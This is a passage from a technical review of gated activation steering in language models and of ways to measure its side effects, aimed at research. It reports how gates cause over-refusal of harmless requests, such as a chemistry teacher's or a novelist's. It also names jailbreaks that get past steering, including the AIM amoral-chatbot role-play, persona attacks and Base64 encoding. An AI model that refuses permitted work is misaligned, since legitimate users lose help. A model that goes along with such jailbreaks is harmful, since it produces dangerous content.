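The tests used seven types of jailbreak built on 100 harmful questions. The utility score averages four results: the share of XSTest's harmless questions that the model answers, its success on general instructions, its accuracy on MATH, and its accuracy on GSM8K.

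| | Attacks resisted, Llama 3.1 8B | Attacks resisted, Qwen2.5 7B | Attacks resisted, Gemma 2 9B | Utility, Llama | Utility, Qwen | Utility, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 48.0% | 20.6% | 24.7% | 67.1 | 77.6 | 63.8 |
| Refusal vector without a gate | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 29.1 | 19.7 | 2.4 |
| CAST | 80.6% | 67.3% | 73.0% | 30.2 | 30.1 | 25.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 97.3% | 98.2% | 67.3 | 75.9 | 62.4 |

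AlphaSteer resisted nearly as many attacks as the ungated vector did and lost less than 2 points of utility in each model. On these benchmarks, it nearly removes the conflict between refusal and ordinary tasks.

### Adjusting the strength at each token

A gate that reads only the prompt applies one verdict to the whole reply. Dynamically scaled activation steering (DSAS) computes a new value at every token and in every steered layer. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, use the output of a logistic regression:

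g(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

The value g lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability that the activation comes from text with the unwanted behaviour. DSAS mixes the original and the steered activation in this proportion, so it works with any steering method. With CAA, the mixture (1 − g)h + g(h + αv) simplifies to h + αgv.

The researchers trained w and b on 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. They averaged the activations over each sentence because nobody had labelled which words made a sentence toxic. With so few examples and so many entries in each average, a classifier could separate the two groups by chance, so they first reduced each average to its five main components. If the classifier can't separate the groups in a layer, its output stays near 0.5 and every token there gets about half the push.

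To compare the methods, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues chose, for each one, the steering strength that reduced toxic output most without lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3% or raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by more than 5%.

| Toxic output | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4% | 6.9% | 16.3% |
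| CAA without a gate | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

The gate lowered toxicity further in all three models, with about the same loss of ability. In Gemma 2 2B, plain CAA did better than both CAST and AlphaSteer, so a gate does not guarantee a better result than an ungated vector with a carefully chosen strength.

Token-level gates also have many more opportunities for false alarms. If a gate had an independent 2% chance of opening by mistake on each token, it would open on an average of 6 tokens in a harmless 300-token reply, and 99.8% of such replies would contain at least one mistake. Each mistake is smaller than steering the whole reply, but any word it changes becomes part of the model's input for the rest of the reply.

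**Copying what a prompt does.** Prompting often works better than steering, so in *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how a prompt changes a model's activations. They had a model write a reply with an added instruction, such as one to be sycophantic, and then ran the same reply through the model without the instruction. The difference between the two sets of activations is the instruction's effect at each token. This effect was strong at some tokens and almost absent at others, whereas ordinary steering is equally strong at every token.

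Their prompt steering replacement (PSR) models learn to reproduce this pattern. The gate is:

g(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

The gate's output has no upper limit, so the gate both switches steering on and off and sets its strength at each token. The researchers trained w, b and the steering vector together to minimise the squared difference between the steered activations and those the prompt produced. They used only replies in which the prompt had worked and the text was coherent.

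The researchers compared methods on three persona traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) at the strength where coherence was 80 out of 100. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a constant-strength vector at one layer had a trait score of 89.0, and a PSR model at the same layer had a score of 98.8. Both had the same training objective, so the learned strength accounts for the difference. When the researchers steered every layer, the constant-strength vector scored 98.9 and PSR scored 99.2, so the gate had little room to improve the result.

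PSR did less well at replacing format instructions. When the instruction was removed from IFEval prompts, steering along one direction could not reproduce many of the instruction types. Training the model to give the right output, instead of matching its activations, raised the success rate of single-layer PSR to 55–66% in four models, compared with 62–86% for prompting. On AxBench, PSR in every layer of Gemma 2 2B scored 0.87 out of 2 and prompting scored 0.73, but the steered answers were noticeably less relevant to the question.

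Unlike the other gates, PSR assumes the developer wants the behaviour and learns where in a reply to steer. Heyman and Vandeputte found that examples showing the behaviour were enough for training, and in most experiments they penalised the gate for staying almost closed throughout a reply. This training doesn't teach the gate to leave unrelated requests alone, so a developer who wants that would need to add neutral examples or a separate gate.

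### Choosing which dimensions to steer

Even when steering is needed, adding the whole vector changes every entry of the activation, including entries that carry no information about the behaviour. GAPS therefore multiplies each entry of v by two masks, each either 0 or 1, on top of a gate such as CAST or DSAS:

h′ = h + α g(h) (m_sep × m_post(h) × v), multiplied entry by entry

The separability mask, m_sep, is fixed in advance. For each dimension, Fereidouni and colleagues estimate the probability that a random example of the unwanted behaviour has a higher value than a random example of the wanted one. A probability of 0.5 means that the dimension carries no such information. They keep it only if the estimate is more than seven standard deviations from 0.5, where:

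standard deviation = √[(n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁n₂)]

With 700 examples of each kind this is 0.0154, so a dimension needs a probability below about 0.39 or above 0.61.

The posterior mask, m_post, depends on the current activation. A dimension that could express toxicity may not be doing so at the current token, and steering it then would only disturb the model. The researchers fit one bell curve to the dimension's values in unwanted text and another to its values in wanted text. They steer the dimension only if its current value is more likely under the curve for unwanted text.

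Suppose a dimension averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in other text, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. A value of 1.5 is e (about 2.72) times as likely under the toxic curve as under the other, so the probability of toxicity is 2.72/3.72, or 73%, and the mask is 1, while at 0.5 the probability is 27% and the mask is 0. The mask switches at a value of 1, halfway between the averages.

This calculation assumes that toxic and ordinary text are equally common. If only 1% of text is toxic, a value of 1.5 implies a 2.7% probability that the text is toxic, and the dimension's value would have to exceed 3.3 before the text was more likely toxic than not. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest that developers who expect mostly harmless text could lower the assumed share of toxic text to make the mask more cautious, but they did not test this.

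They compared the methods under the same kind of budget as the DSAS study, except that they measured MMLU by the probability of the correct option. They also steered the models away from seven everyday concepts, such as football and clouds.

| | Toxic output, Gemma 3 4B | Toxic output, Qwen3 1.7B | Concept remaining, Gemma | Concept remaining, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.5% | 6.4% | 100% | 100% |
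| CAST | 3.7% | 3.6% | 65% | 67% |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.1% | 2.1% | 49% | 61% |
| DSAS | 3.5% | 4.1% | 68% | 66% |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.5% | 2.3% | 53% | 59% |

The masks helped in every comparison, and most in Gemma. Most of the benefit came from the posterior mask, which by itself did better than the separability mask in seven of eight settings. For toxicity in Qwen with DSAS, the posterior mask alone reached 1.9%, which was better than the two masks together.

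Steering still reduced the model's performance. At the strongest Gemma setting, the probability of the correct MMLU option fell from 0.586 to 0.569 and perplexity rose from 16.1 to 16.5, which used almost the whole budget for such losses. The masks also treat each dimension separately, so they could miss a behaviour that shows only in a combination of dimensions.

### Capping departures from the assistant persona

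The same idea can keep a model in its usual persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions in 275 roles, such as a ghost, a bard or a consultant. They subtracted the average activation for fully played roles from the average for the default assistant. This gave a direction, the Assistant Axis, that measures how far a model has moved from its usual persona.

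Always pushing along this axis would interfere with every request. Activation capping pushes only when the activation falls below a minimum value τ on the axis, and then only as far as that minimum. If v has length 1, the amount it adds along v is:

α g(h) = max(0, τ − h · v)

With τ = 5, an activation at 3 is raised by 2, one at 4.9 is raised by 0.1, and one at 7 is left unchanged. A borderline activation therefore changes very little, whereas CAST would apply the full vector as soon as the activation crossed the threshold.

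Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the values in their role-playing data and capped activations in several layers at once, 46 to 53 in Qwen 3 32B and 56 to 71 in Llama 3.3 70B. Harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, arithmetic and emotional intelligence. They chose this setting from many because it best balanced these same measures, so performance might drop somewhat more on new tasks.

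They also replayed conversations in which the model had gradually left its normal persona. In one, a user became attached to Llama and said they wanted to leave the world behind. The unsteered model endorsed this, while the capped model recognised signs of serious distress.

Legitimate requests can move a model along the axis too. Coding questions, checklists and how-to requests kept the models close to the assistant persona, while requests to write in a particular voice, emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away. A novelist who asks for a rougher, more ironic narrator could therefore trigger the cap without doing anything harmful. None of the four benchmarks tested creative writing, so it is unknown how much the cap would harm such users' work.

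### Inputs that differ from the calibration data

Every gate depends on examples that its designers chose, so its threshold can be wrong for other inputs. Lu and colleagues calibrated the cap in English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) measured where the normal assistant persona of Qwen3-32B lies in 31 languages. Its average was below the cap in every language except English, so an English cap would alter ordinary replies to most of the world's users.

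The shortfall was greatest in languages with little text on the web. Yoo and colleagues also built a separate axis for each language. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. The axes from two independent Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.89, so noise is unlikely to explain the difference between Swahili and English.

This experiment measured where activations fall, but not how capping affects answers. The extra steering might make the model safer, because steering toward the assistant persona reduced harmful answers to one persona jailbreak from 51% to 23% across nine languages. Its effect on answers to a Swahili speaker's ordinary questions is untested. Yoo and colleagues recommend calibrating the threshold separately for each language.

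Attackers can also change the input on purpose. In tests by Sheng and colleagues, CAST raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's resistance to one automated jailbreak from 19% to 99%. Against AIM, which tells the model to play an amoral chatbot, resistance was 25% with or without steering. The gate missed this attack, although it had treated maths problems as malicious.

When a gate operates in several layers, steering in earlier layers can change the inputs to later ones. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained each layer's classifier on unsteered activations, so in use the later classifiers can receive inputs that differ from their training data. This may do little harm, because an activation that has already moved away from toxicity is steered less strongly. A version of DSAS that they trained with steering switched on performed about as well, which also suggests that the mismatch matters little.

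### Gates that still cost accuracy

Harmless requests are hardest for a gate to handle when they resemble harmful ones. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) collected, for each model, 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered. Another model then wrote 19 harmful variants of each prompt and 10 harmless requests, five that copied the prompt's structure and five that used its dangerous words in an innocent context. The paper tested plain refusal steering and three gated methods, including AdaSteer, which adjusts the steering strength according to how harmful the activation appears.

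| | Harmful refused, Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless answered, Llama | MMLU, Llama | Harmful refused, Gemma 3 4B | Harmless answered, Gemma | MMLU, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 31.2% | 97.1% | 68.3% | 18.2% | 98.8% | 58.4% |
| No gate | 88.4% | 47.8% | 62.1% | 87.1% | 28.4% | 41.2% |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | 68.2% | 58.5% | 76.8% | 57.9% |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | 62.5% | 87.6% | 86.7% | 54.4% |
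| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | 65.8% | 65.8% | 94.8% | 48.2% |

With each of the three gates, models answered more harmless requests than with plain steering, but Llama still refused 26% to 35% of them. The refusal rate with CAST was 29%, compared with 2% to 6% on the general instructions in Lee and colleagues' test. Canesse and colleagues chose their requests to be difficult, so their results are not everyday false alarm rates. The rate depends heavily on who is using the model, and a chemistry teacher or a security engineer would trigger the gate far more often than most people.

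Over-refusal and accuracy loss occurred separately. CAST barely lowered Llama's MMLU accuracy but blocked about a quarter of the harmless requests that the model had previously answered. AlphaSteer blocked almost none of the harmless requests to Gemma but lowered its MMLU accuracy by 10 points. Across the four models in the main test, AlphaSteer lowered MMLU accuracy by 2.5 to 10.3 points, which is hard to reconcile with the nearly unchanged utility that its designers reported.

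A likely explanation is that the null-space derivation protects only activations that resemble the harmless calibration prompts. MMLU's exam questions may activate directions that those prompts did not, and Sheng and colleagues did not include MMLU among their main utility tests. Canesse and colleagues also chose their own settings on separate validation data, and they note that all these methods are sensitive to such choices.

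The cause of the false alarms also varied. In Llama, AlphaSteer mostly refused harmless requests that shared the structure of a harmful one, and seldom those that shared only its words. In the same model, AdaSteer often refused harmless requests because of their words. CAST reacted more to structure in Llama and more to words in Gemma. A developer who tests a gate only on harmless requests with alarming words could therefore miss much of the over-refusal.

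### Requests that trigger the gate and still deserve an answer

Better calibration can reduce false alarms, but it can't help when the gate correctly detects its target and the user still needs the content that steering suppresses. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a model away from bananas, as a harmless stand-in for toxic content, and gave it the start of an arithmetic problem about a monkey that eats 20 bananas for breakfast. The gate correctly detected bananas. The model then continued the problem with the monkey eating cheese under one steering method, and apples, a pear and oranges under another.

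This was a success by the experiment's standard, because the model stopped writing about bananas and stayed fairly fluent, but it was a failure for a user who wanted to know how many bananas the monkey ate. The same conflict arises when a moderator asks for a translation of an abusive message or a historian asks what a propaganda leaflet said, because a correct answer has to repeat the unwanted content.

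The gate equation has no term for the answer the task requires, so when g(h) reaches 1, steering conflicts with the task as directly as it would without a gate. A more accurate detector of toxic text would make this worse, because it would open the gate more reliably on the moderator's request.

The developer could narrow the condition, for example from all toxic text to toxic text that the model addresses to the user. This requires contrast examples that separate the two, and activations that differ enough for the gate to distinguish them. Adding exceptions as further rules can weaken the existing rules. When Lee and colleagues combined a rule that induced refusal on some subjects with one that suppressed it on others, the rules could conflict and the induced refusals became weaker.

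In other cases, the right behaviour depends on something outside the prompt. Lee and colleagues point out that medical advice may be harmful from one chatbot and essential from another. A gate can detect a medical question in both, but the developer has to decide how each one should respond.

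## How to measure collateral damage

A developer who steers a chatbot to refuse certain requests also has to find out what else the steering changes. The measured changes depend heavily on which behaviours the test covers, what the steering is compared with and how strong it is.

### Which behaviours to check

A method is specific if it changes only the behaviour it targets. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, by Goyal and Daumé, splits this requirement into three. General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it keeps closely related behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests when the vector is meant to reduce over-refusal. Robust specificity means that it keeps this related behaviour when the prompts change, for example when a user adds a jailbreak. Of twelve earlier papers they reviewed, eight had checked general abilities,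 two a related behaviour and none robustness.

In their case study, they steered four models to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. One of the five methods was designed to protect justified refusals. It finds a direction for false refusals, makes it perpendicular to the direction for justified ones, and removes the resulting direction from the activations. The table shows each score without steering and then with this method.

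| | Harmless questions answered | MMLU accuracy | Safe replies to harmful requests | Safe replies when a jailbreak is added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 93% | 55% → 54% | 97% → 94% | 55% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% → 91% | 62% → 60% | 88% → 93% | 60% → 48% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 96% | 49% → 51% | 95% → 96% | 92% → 83% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 72% | 29% → 29% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 50% |

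A developer who ran only the first three checks would have approved the steering in all four models. The last check combined 100 harmful requests with 25 jailbreaks, and safety fell in every model. It also fell with each of the other four methods.

Goyal and Daumé chose the steering strength by comparing how often the model complied with harmless and harmful requests, none of which used jailbreaks. The tuning therefore protected the behaviour measured in the third column but not the fourth. They also plotted the activations in two dimensions and found that harmful requests with a jailbreak lay close to harmless ones, so a change that makes the model answer harmless questions would affect jailbroken requests too. Jailbreaks also exposed most of the damage in the safety audit of CAA vectors.

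Refusal is only one behaviour that steering might disturb. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, the successor to *SteeringControl*, used 18 datasets covering nine areas related to safety. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to suppress refusal, to hallucinate less or to show less bias, and measured what happened on the datasets outside the target area. They summarise these side effects as entanglement:

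entanglement = √[mean of (score after − score before)²]

Squaring the changes stops gains and losses from cancelling. If one score rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 10. Squaring also gives large changes more weight. Changes of −2, +1, 0 and −20 points have an average size of 5.75 but an entanglement of about 10. Entanglement counts improvements as side effects, so a developer still needs the separate scores to know whether a change is an improvement.

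The largest side effects were in moral and political judgments and in social behaviours, such as sycophancy and encouraging users to prolong a conversation. One social behaviour worsened by 76%. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right, which would be hard to predict from the steering objective.

Entanglement on reasoning tests stayed below 2%, but this is less reassuring than it seems because the tests were multiple-choice and the standard setup had already excluded any setting that changed the model's output too much on ordinary instructions. When Siu and colleagues dropped that filter, steering against refusal and hallucination became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. Replacing the filter with a CAST gate brought entanglement back down for refusal. The gate worked poorly for bias because the bias prompts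 resembled ordinary ones, so it opened too often.

### How to choose the strength

Entanglement depends on steering strength, so a fair test needs a better rule for choosing that strength than a vendor's default, which Sprejer and colleagues used for Auto Steer. Raj starts with the loss a developer is willing to accept and looks for the most target behaviour achievable within that limit.

The method protects three benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. At each strength α, it estimates the change in accuracy on each benchmark and takes the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, which is a cautious estimate of the loss. A strength is allowed if even the worst of the three lower ends stays within the budget ε:

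lowest of the three lower bounds ≥ −ε

Among the allowed strengths, the method picks the one with the largest gain in the target behaviour. Plotting that gain against the budget gives what Raj calls the behaviour-capability frontier. An invented example shows how it works, with all changes in percentage points:

| Strength α | Gain in behaviour | Lower bound, MMLU | Lower bound, ARC | Lower bound, HellaSwag |
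|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| 1.0 | 9 | −1.6 | −2.4 | −1.9 |
| 1.5 | 13 | −2.7 | −4.2 | −3.1 |
| 2.0 | 12 | −6.5 | −5.8 | −4.9 |

If accuracy may drop by at most 1 point on any benchmark, the only steering allowed is α = 0.5, with a gain of 4. A limit of 3 points allows α = 1.0, with a gain of 9. It rules out α = 1.5 because ARC and HellaSwag would drop by more than 3 points, although MMLU would not. A limit of 5 points allows α = 1.5. The strongest setting is never worth choosing, because it reduces accuracy more and produces less of the behaviour.

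The developer then freezes the vector, layer and strength and tests them on new questions, because the search favours settings that did well by chance. A strength whose lower bound barely met the budget on one set of questions could easily miss it on the next, even if the steering has the same effect.

Raj applied the procedure to Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, steering each model toward and away from seven behaviours, for a total of 56 combinations. A setting passed if steering still produced a gain in behaviour on the new questions and all three benchmarks stayed within the budget.

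| Budget | Combinations with any steering allowed | Behaviour confirmed | Benchmarks within budget | Survived both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 23 | 9 | 9 of 24 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 48 | 44 | 40 of 55 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | – | – | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |

At the 1-point budget, nearly every failure came from the benchmarks. These failures don't necessarily mean that steering did more harm than expected, because 1 point is close to the smallest change a test of this size can detect. Suppose steering turns 2% of answers from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right. The average change is zero, but with 1,500 questions the 95% interval reaches down to about −1 point. With any more switching, steering would fail the budget even without a real loss in accuracy. Raj also warns that the strict budget is sensitive to this uncertainty.

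A damage budget protects only the benchmarks it includes. At the 3-point setting, accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 points on GSM8K, an arithmetic benchmark the budget did not include. The results for individual conditions are uncertain because each was tested on the same small set of 64 questions. If steering changes whether a fifth of the answers are right, the 95% interval extends about 11 points either side of the measured change. The intervals supported a drop in only 14 of the 56 conditions and overlapped zero in the other 42. For those 42, the test was too small to show whether steering harmed arithmetic.

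The drop is plausible because the steering acts on every token of a written solution. Perplexity on Wikipedia text also rose by an average of 6.63%. A developer whose users need arithmetic should therefore include a written arithmetic test with many more than 64 questions in the protected set.

Two-option questions can also be misleading about the steered behaviour. Raj used them to select steering strengths, then had GPT-5.6 Sol rate open-ended replies from 0 to 4. Average sycophancy changed as intended, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 when steered down and 2.77 when steered up. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether it was steered up or down. Llama 3.1 also failed to finish its replies to 12 prompts within a 4,096-token limit, which two-option questions could not have revealed.

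### Random and shuffled vectors

Even a large change in the target behaviour doesn't prove that the steering vector represents that behaviour. Steering might make a model agree less with a user's mistake only because it disturbs the model's activations. To rule this out, researchers compare the vector with controls that disturb the model without carrying the intended meaning.

The simplest control is a random vector of the same length as the steering vector, but it may disturb the model less, because a model is more sensitive to some directions than to others. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) instead matches vectors by how much they disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts. It measures the disturbance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after steering, which is zero when they are identical. For small changes, the divergence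 grows with the square of the steering strength, so a random vector that causes a quarter of the steering vector's divergence at the same strength must be made twice as strong to match it.

One experiment compared an anti-sycophancy vector in Qwen3-14B with 320 random vectors on 128 questions, with every vector adjusted to a divergence of about 0.1. The anti-sycophancy vector shifted the score toward the intended answer by 4.23, while the random vectors shifted it by 1.12 on average, about a quarter as much. Part of a vector's apparently specific effect can therefore come from disturbing the model at all, though none of the random vectors had as large an effect as the anti-sycophancy vector.

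Another control keeps the original examples but shuffles their labels. A coin toss decides which member of each pair counts as showing the behaviour, and the researchers build a new vector from the shuffled pairs. This is meant to remove the meaning and keep everything else, but it often fails. Suppose four pairs all differ by (3, −1), so the steering vector is also (3, −1). Reversing one pair gives an average of (1.5, −0.5), which points in the same direction, so scaling it up to match the original reproduces the original vector.

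Real pairs differ from one another, so the overlap is only partial. In the Qwen3-14B test, a quarter of the 320 shuffled vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the real one. Because four of them outperformed it, the real vector narrowly failed a statistical test that the researchers had fixed in advance, even though those four were close copies of it, with similarities above 0.80.

Adding more pairs doesn't fix the problem. The typical size of the overlap is roughly:

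A = typical length of a pair's difference along the steering vector / typical length of the whole difference

Both lengths shrink at the same rate when researchers average over more shuffled pairs, so the ratio stays the same. In the Qwen3-14B test, A was 0.61, and the measured spread of the similarities was 0.58. Researchers can calculate A from the stored activations without running the model again. Luo, Liang and Xuan recommend publishing it with each control's similarity to the real vector.

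The overlap helps explain one of Raj's results. Across 109 steering settings, the real vectors raised the probability of the intended option by 12.4 points on average, while random, shuffled and equal-disturbance vectors all averaged close to zero. But the real vector clearly beat its random controls of equal length in 96% of settings, its equal-disturbance controls in 84%, and its shuffled controls in only 72.5%. Shuffled vectors point partly along the real vector about as often as partly against it, so their effects cancel in the average, but individual ones can be strong.

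Raj's random controls may also have averaged zero because their effects cancelled out. Half the settings steered toward a behaviour and half away from it, so a disturbance that always moved the score in the same direction would have counted as a gain in one half and a loss in the other. This could explain why the result differs from the one in *SteerCheck*, where random vectors had a clear average effect. Reporting the controls separately for each steering direction would show whether this happened.

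A vector that outperforms random vectors is not necessarily unique. In the *SteerCheck* experiment, vectors with a similarity of only about 0.3 to the real vector produced 73% of its effect. This result covers one behaviour at one layer of one model, but it is a reason to be careful about calling any vector "the" direction for a trait.

### Prompting as the alternative

Comparing a steering vector with random vectors tests whether its effects are specific to that vector. A developer also needs to know whether steering works better than prompting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The task was to bring a given concept into the model's answers, and there were 500 concepts in all. GPT-4o-mini scored how clearly each concept appeared, from 0 to 2.

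Their evaluation suite, SteerScope, combines eleven measures of side effects:

- the relevance and fluency of the replies
- accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA, MATH and SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests
- instruction following on IFEval
- two measures of social bias from BBQ
- the rate of harmful answers and the rate of false refusals on JailbreakBench

The composite side effect is the unweighted average of the losses on eleven measures, after each loss is divided by the range of possible scores, which is 2 for relevance and fluency and 1 for the rest. If relevance falls from 1.8 to 1.0, accuracy on MATH falls from 40% to 30% and nothing else changes, the losses are 0.8/2 = 0.40 and 0.10, and the composite is 0.50/11, or about 0.05. The composite looks small even though many users would notice that loss of relevance at once.

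Every activation steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting also had a larger composite side effect. A-PSR, the version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method that steers every layer, raised the concept score in the 9B model by 1.30 points, with a composite side effect of 0.12. In a smaller test of 50 concepts on the 2B model, it raised the concept score by 1.31 and lowered relevance by 0.48, compared with 0.96 and 0.11 for prompting. Steering therefore remains an option for a developer who needs more of a behaviour than a prompt can produce and can accept the side effects.

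Weighting every measure equally doesn't suit every developer. Someone who runs a tutoring service, for example, would care more about MATH than about jailbreaks. Yang and colleagues therefore drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any other setting beat prompting on both the concept score and the composite. None did in 99.8% of draws for the 2B model and 99.9% for the 9B model. When they drew weights that put nearly everything on a few measures, the figures fell to 88.6% and 92.1%, so the result is somewhat less robust for a developer who cares about a single ability.

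Changing the weights in a composite score doesn't stop gains from offsetting losses. If a steering vector makes the model refuse more, harmful answers might fall by 20 points while false refusals rise by 20. With equal weights, the composite score wouldn't change, although users with harmless questions would be much worse off.

The choice of objectives also limits the comparison. The prompts told the model to bring in the concept even if it didn't answer the question, so following them meant losing some relevance. This conflicts with the user's task more directly than a typical product goal such as politeness would. All the single-layer methods also acted at layer 20 in both models, about three quarters of the way up the smaller one but less than halfway up the larger one.

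Judge models add their own errors. Yang and colleagues took their scoring instructions from an earlier study, in which the same judge's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.58, about as well as the human raters correlated with one another (0.57). That supports averaging the judge's scores over thousands of replies, but a single score is weak evidence about the reply it rates. Luo, Liang and Xuan decided in advance that their own judge should reach an F1 score of at least 0.80 against human labels, where 1 is perfect. It reached 0.56, so they relied on human ratings for their main conclusions about free text.

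### Fixing the strength and changing the prompt

In use, a developer sets the strength once, and users then phrase their requests in ways that nobody planned for. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, reproduce this by choosing one strength per method on separate calibration data and keeping it for every later test. They put each method through three gates, in the sense of pass-or-fail checks:

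| Check | Prompts | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability | Ordinary | Steering reliably produces the behaviour |
| Utility | Ordinary | Accuracy on reading, knowledge and language tests stays acceptable |
| Robustness | Changed | The behaviour persists at the same strength |

The prompts are changed by giving the model a role to play, rewriting the template around the question, translating the question, or encoding it in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A method has to pass every check, so success on one cannot make up for failure on another, as it can in a composite score.

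The researchers tested four steering methods on eight behaviours, using multiple-choice questions and six models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families. Some methods failed even with the original prompts. On the hallucination questions, CAA raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy from 58% to 84%, while a vector from principal component analysis lowered it to 28%. On a related score from 0 to 1, CAA raised the same model from 0.59 to 0.78, but the steered model scored only 0.67 with a role-playing prompt. The same change of prompt made almost no difference in Qwen2.5-7B (0.52 and 0.53), but CAA had achieved little in that model even with the original prompt.

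The fall from 0.78 to 0.67 is hard to interpret without an unsteered score for the role-playing prompt. The prompt may have weakened the steering, or it may have lowered the score whether or not the model was steered. A stress test therefore needs an unsteered run for every changed prompt.

Ding and colleagues also choose the steering strength that gives the most control and check accuracy afterwards, so a method that fails the utility check might have passed at a lower strength. Combining their changed prompts with a strength chosen by Raj's budget would avoid this. Their robustness check differs from Goyal and Daumé's, which tests whether a protected behaviour such as refusal survives a jailbreak. Steering that produces its intended behaviour under every kind of prompt could pass Ding and colleagues' check and still leave the model open to attack.

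### Predicting side effects before steering

Developers cannot test every behaviour, so predicting side effects would help them choose which ones to test. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* describes an attempt to do this from unsteered text alone. To check the predictions, the researchers first measured how steering each of about 50 behaviours affected 67 listed behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used 96 prompts, five steering strengths and four replies at each strength, and a judge rated every reply on all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4. This took about 128,000 replies per model.

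Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, depending on the model. A typical side effect changed the rating by 0.20 to 0.25, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors. Most of the variation followed one pattern, in which the model became either more elaborate or more terse. Steering for initiative is therefore likely to produce longer explanations too.

The effects were often one-sided. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Of the pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. Cosine similarity cannot represent this difference because it gives each pair only one value. It explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several adjusted versions explained 23%.

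Raj found a similarly weak link in a test of seven behaviours in four models. Raj steered with one behaviour's vector and measured the change in another behaviour. Across 1,176 measurements, the rank correlation between cosine similarity and that change was 0.290. When Raj ignored the signs to test whether greater overlap meant a larger effect, the correlation was 0.042. Cosine similarity therefore weakly predicts the direction of a side effect and barely predicts its size.

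The forecasting method treats the two behaviours in a pair differently. The steered behaviour i has a steering vector vᵢ. The affected behaviour j has a probe rⱼ, which estimates from an activation how strongly the text shows that behaviour. A matrix W, fitted to unsteered text, estimates how a change at the steered layer will look a few layers later, where the probe reads it. The forecast is:

predicted effect of i on j = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

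In a toy case, let W leave vectors unchanged. Behaviour A has the steering vector (1, 0) and the probe (1, −0.5), and behaviour B has the steering vector (0, 1) and the probe (0.5, 1). The predicted effect is 0.5 for A on B and −0.5 for B on A. Cosine similarity would predict no effect in either direction, because the two steering vectors are perpendicular.

Among the tenth of side effects that it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was worse at predicting size. How easily a behaviour changes under steering in general was a better guide to the largest effects than the method's forecast, but measuring this requires data from steered models. The researchers also excluded between 21 and 30 of the 67 behaviours because their probes could not recognise them reliably.

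At least a fifth of even the top predictions were wrong, so a forecast can help a developer decide what to test first but can't replace the test. This is especially true of safety, because the forecasting study found no positive correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal. Li and colleagues' audit did find such a link, but it used jailbreaks, while the forecasting study pooled ordinary and borderline requests. The similarity may therefore matter mainly under attack. In either case, low similarity doesn't prove that a vector is safe.

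### Crossing the steering with the task

Most of these suites measure damage on tasks unrelated to the steering objective, often averaging the results. They can therefore miss the harm from a direct conflict between steering and the user's task, or obscure it in the average. Research on refusal comes closest to avoiding this problem because it usually tests harmful requests, similar-looking harmless requests and general knowledge separately. Evaluations of other steering objectives need similarly separate tests.

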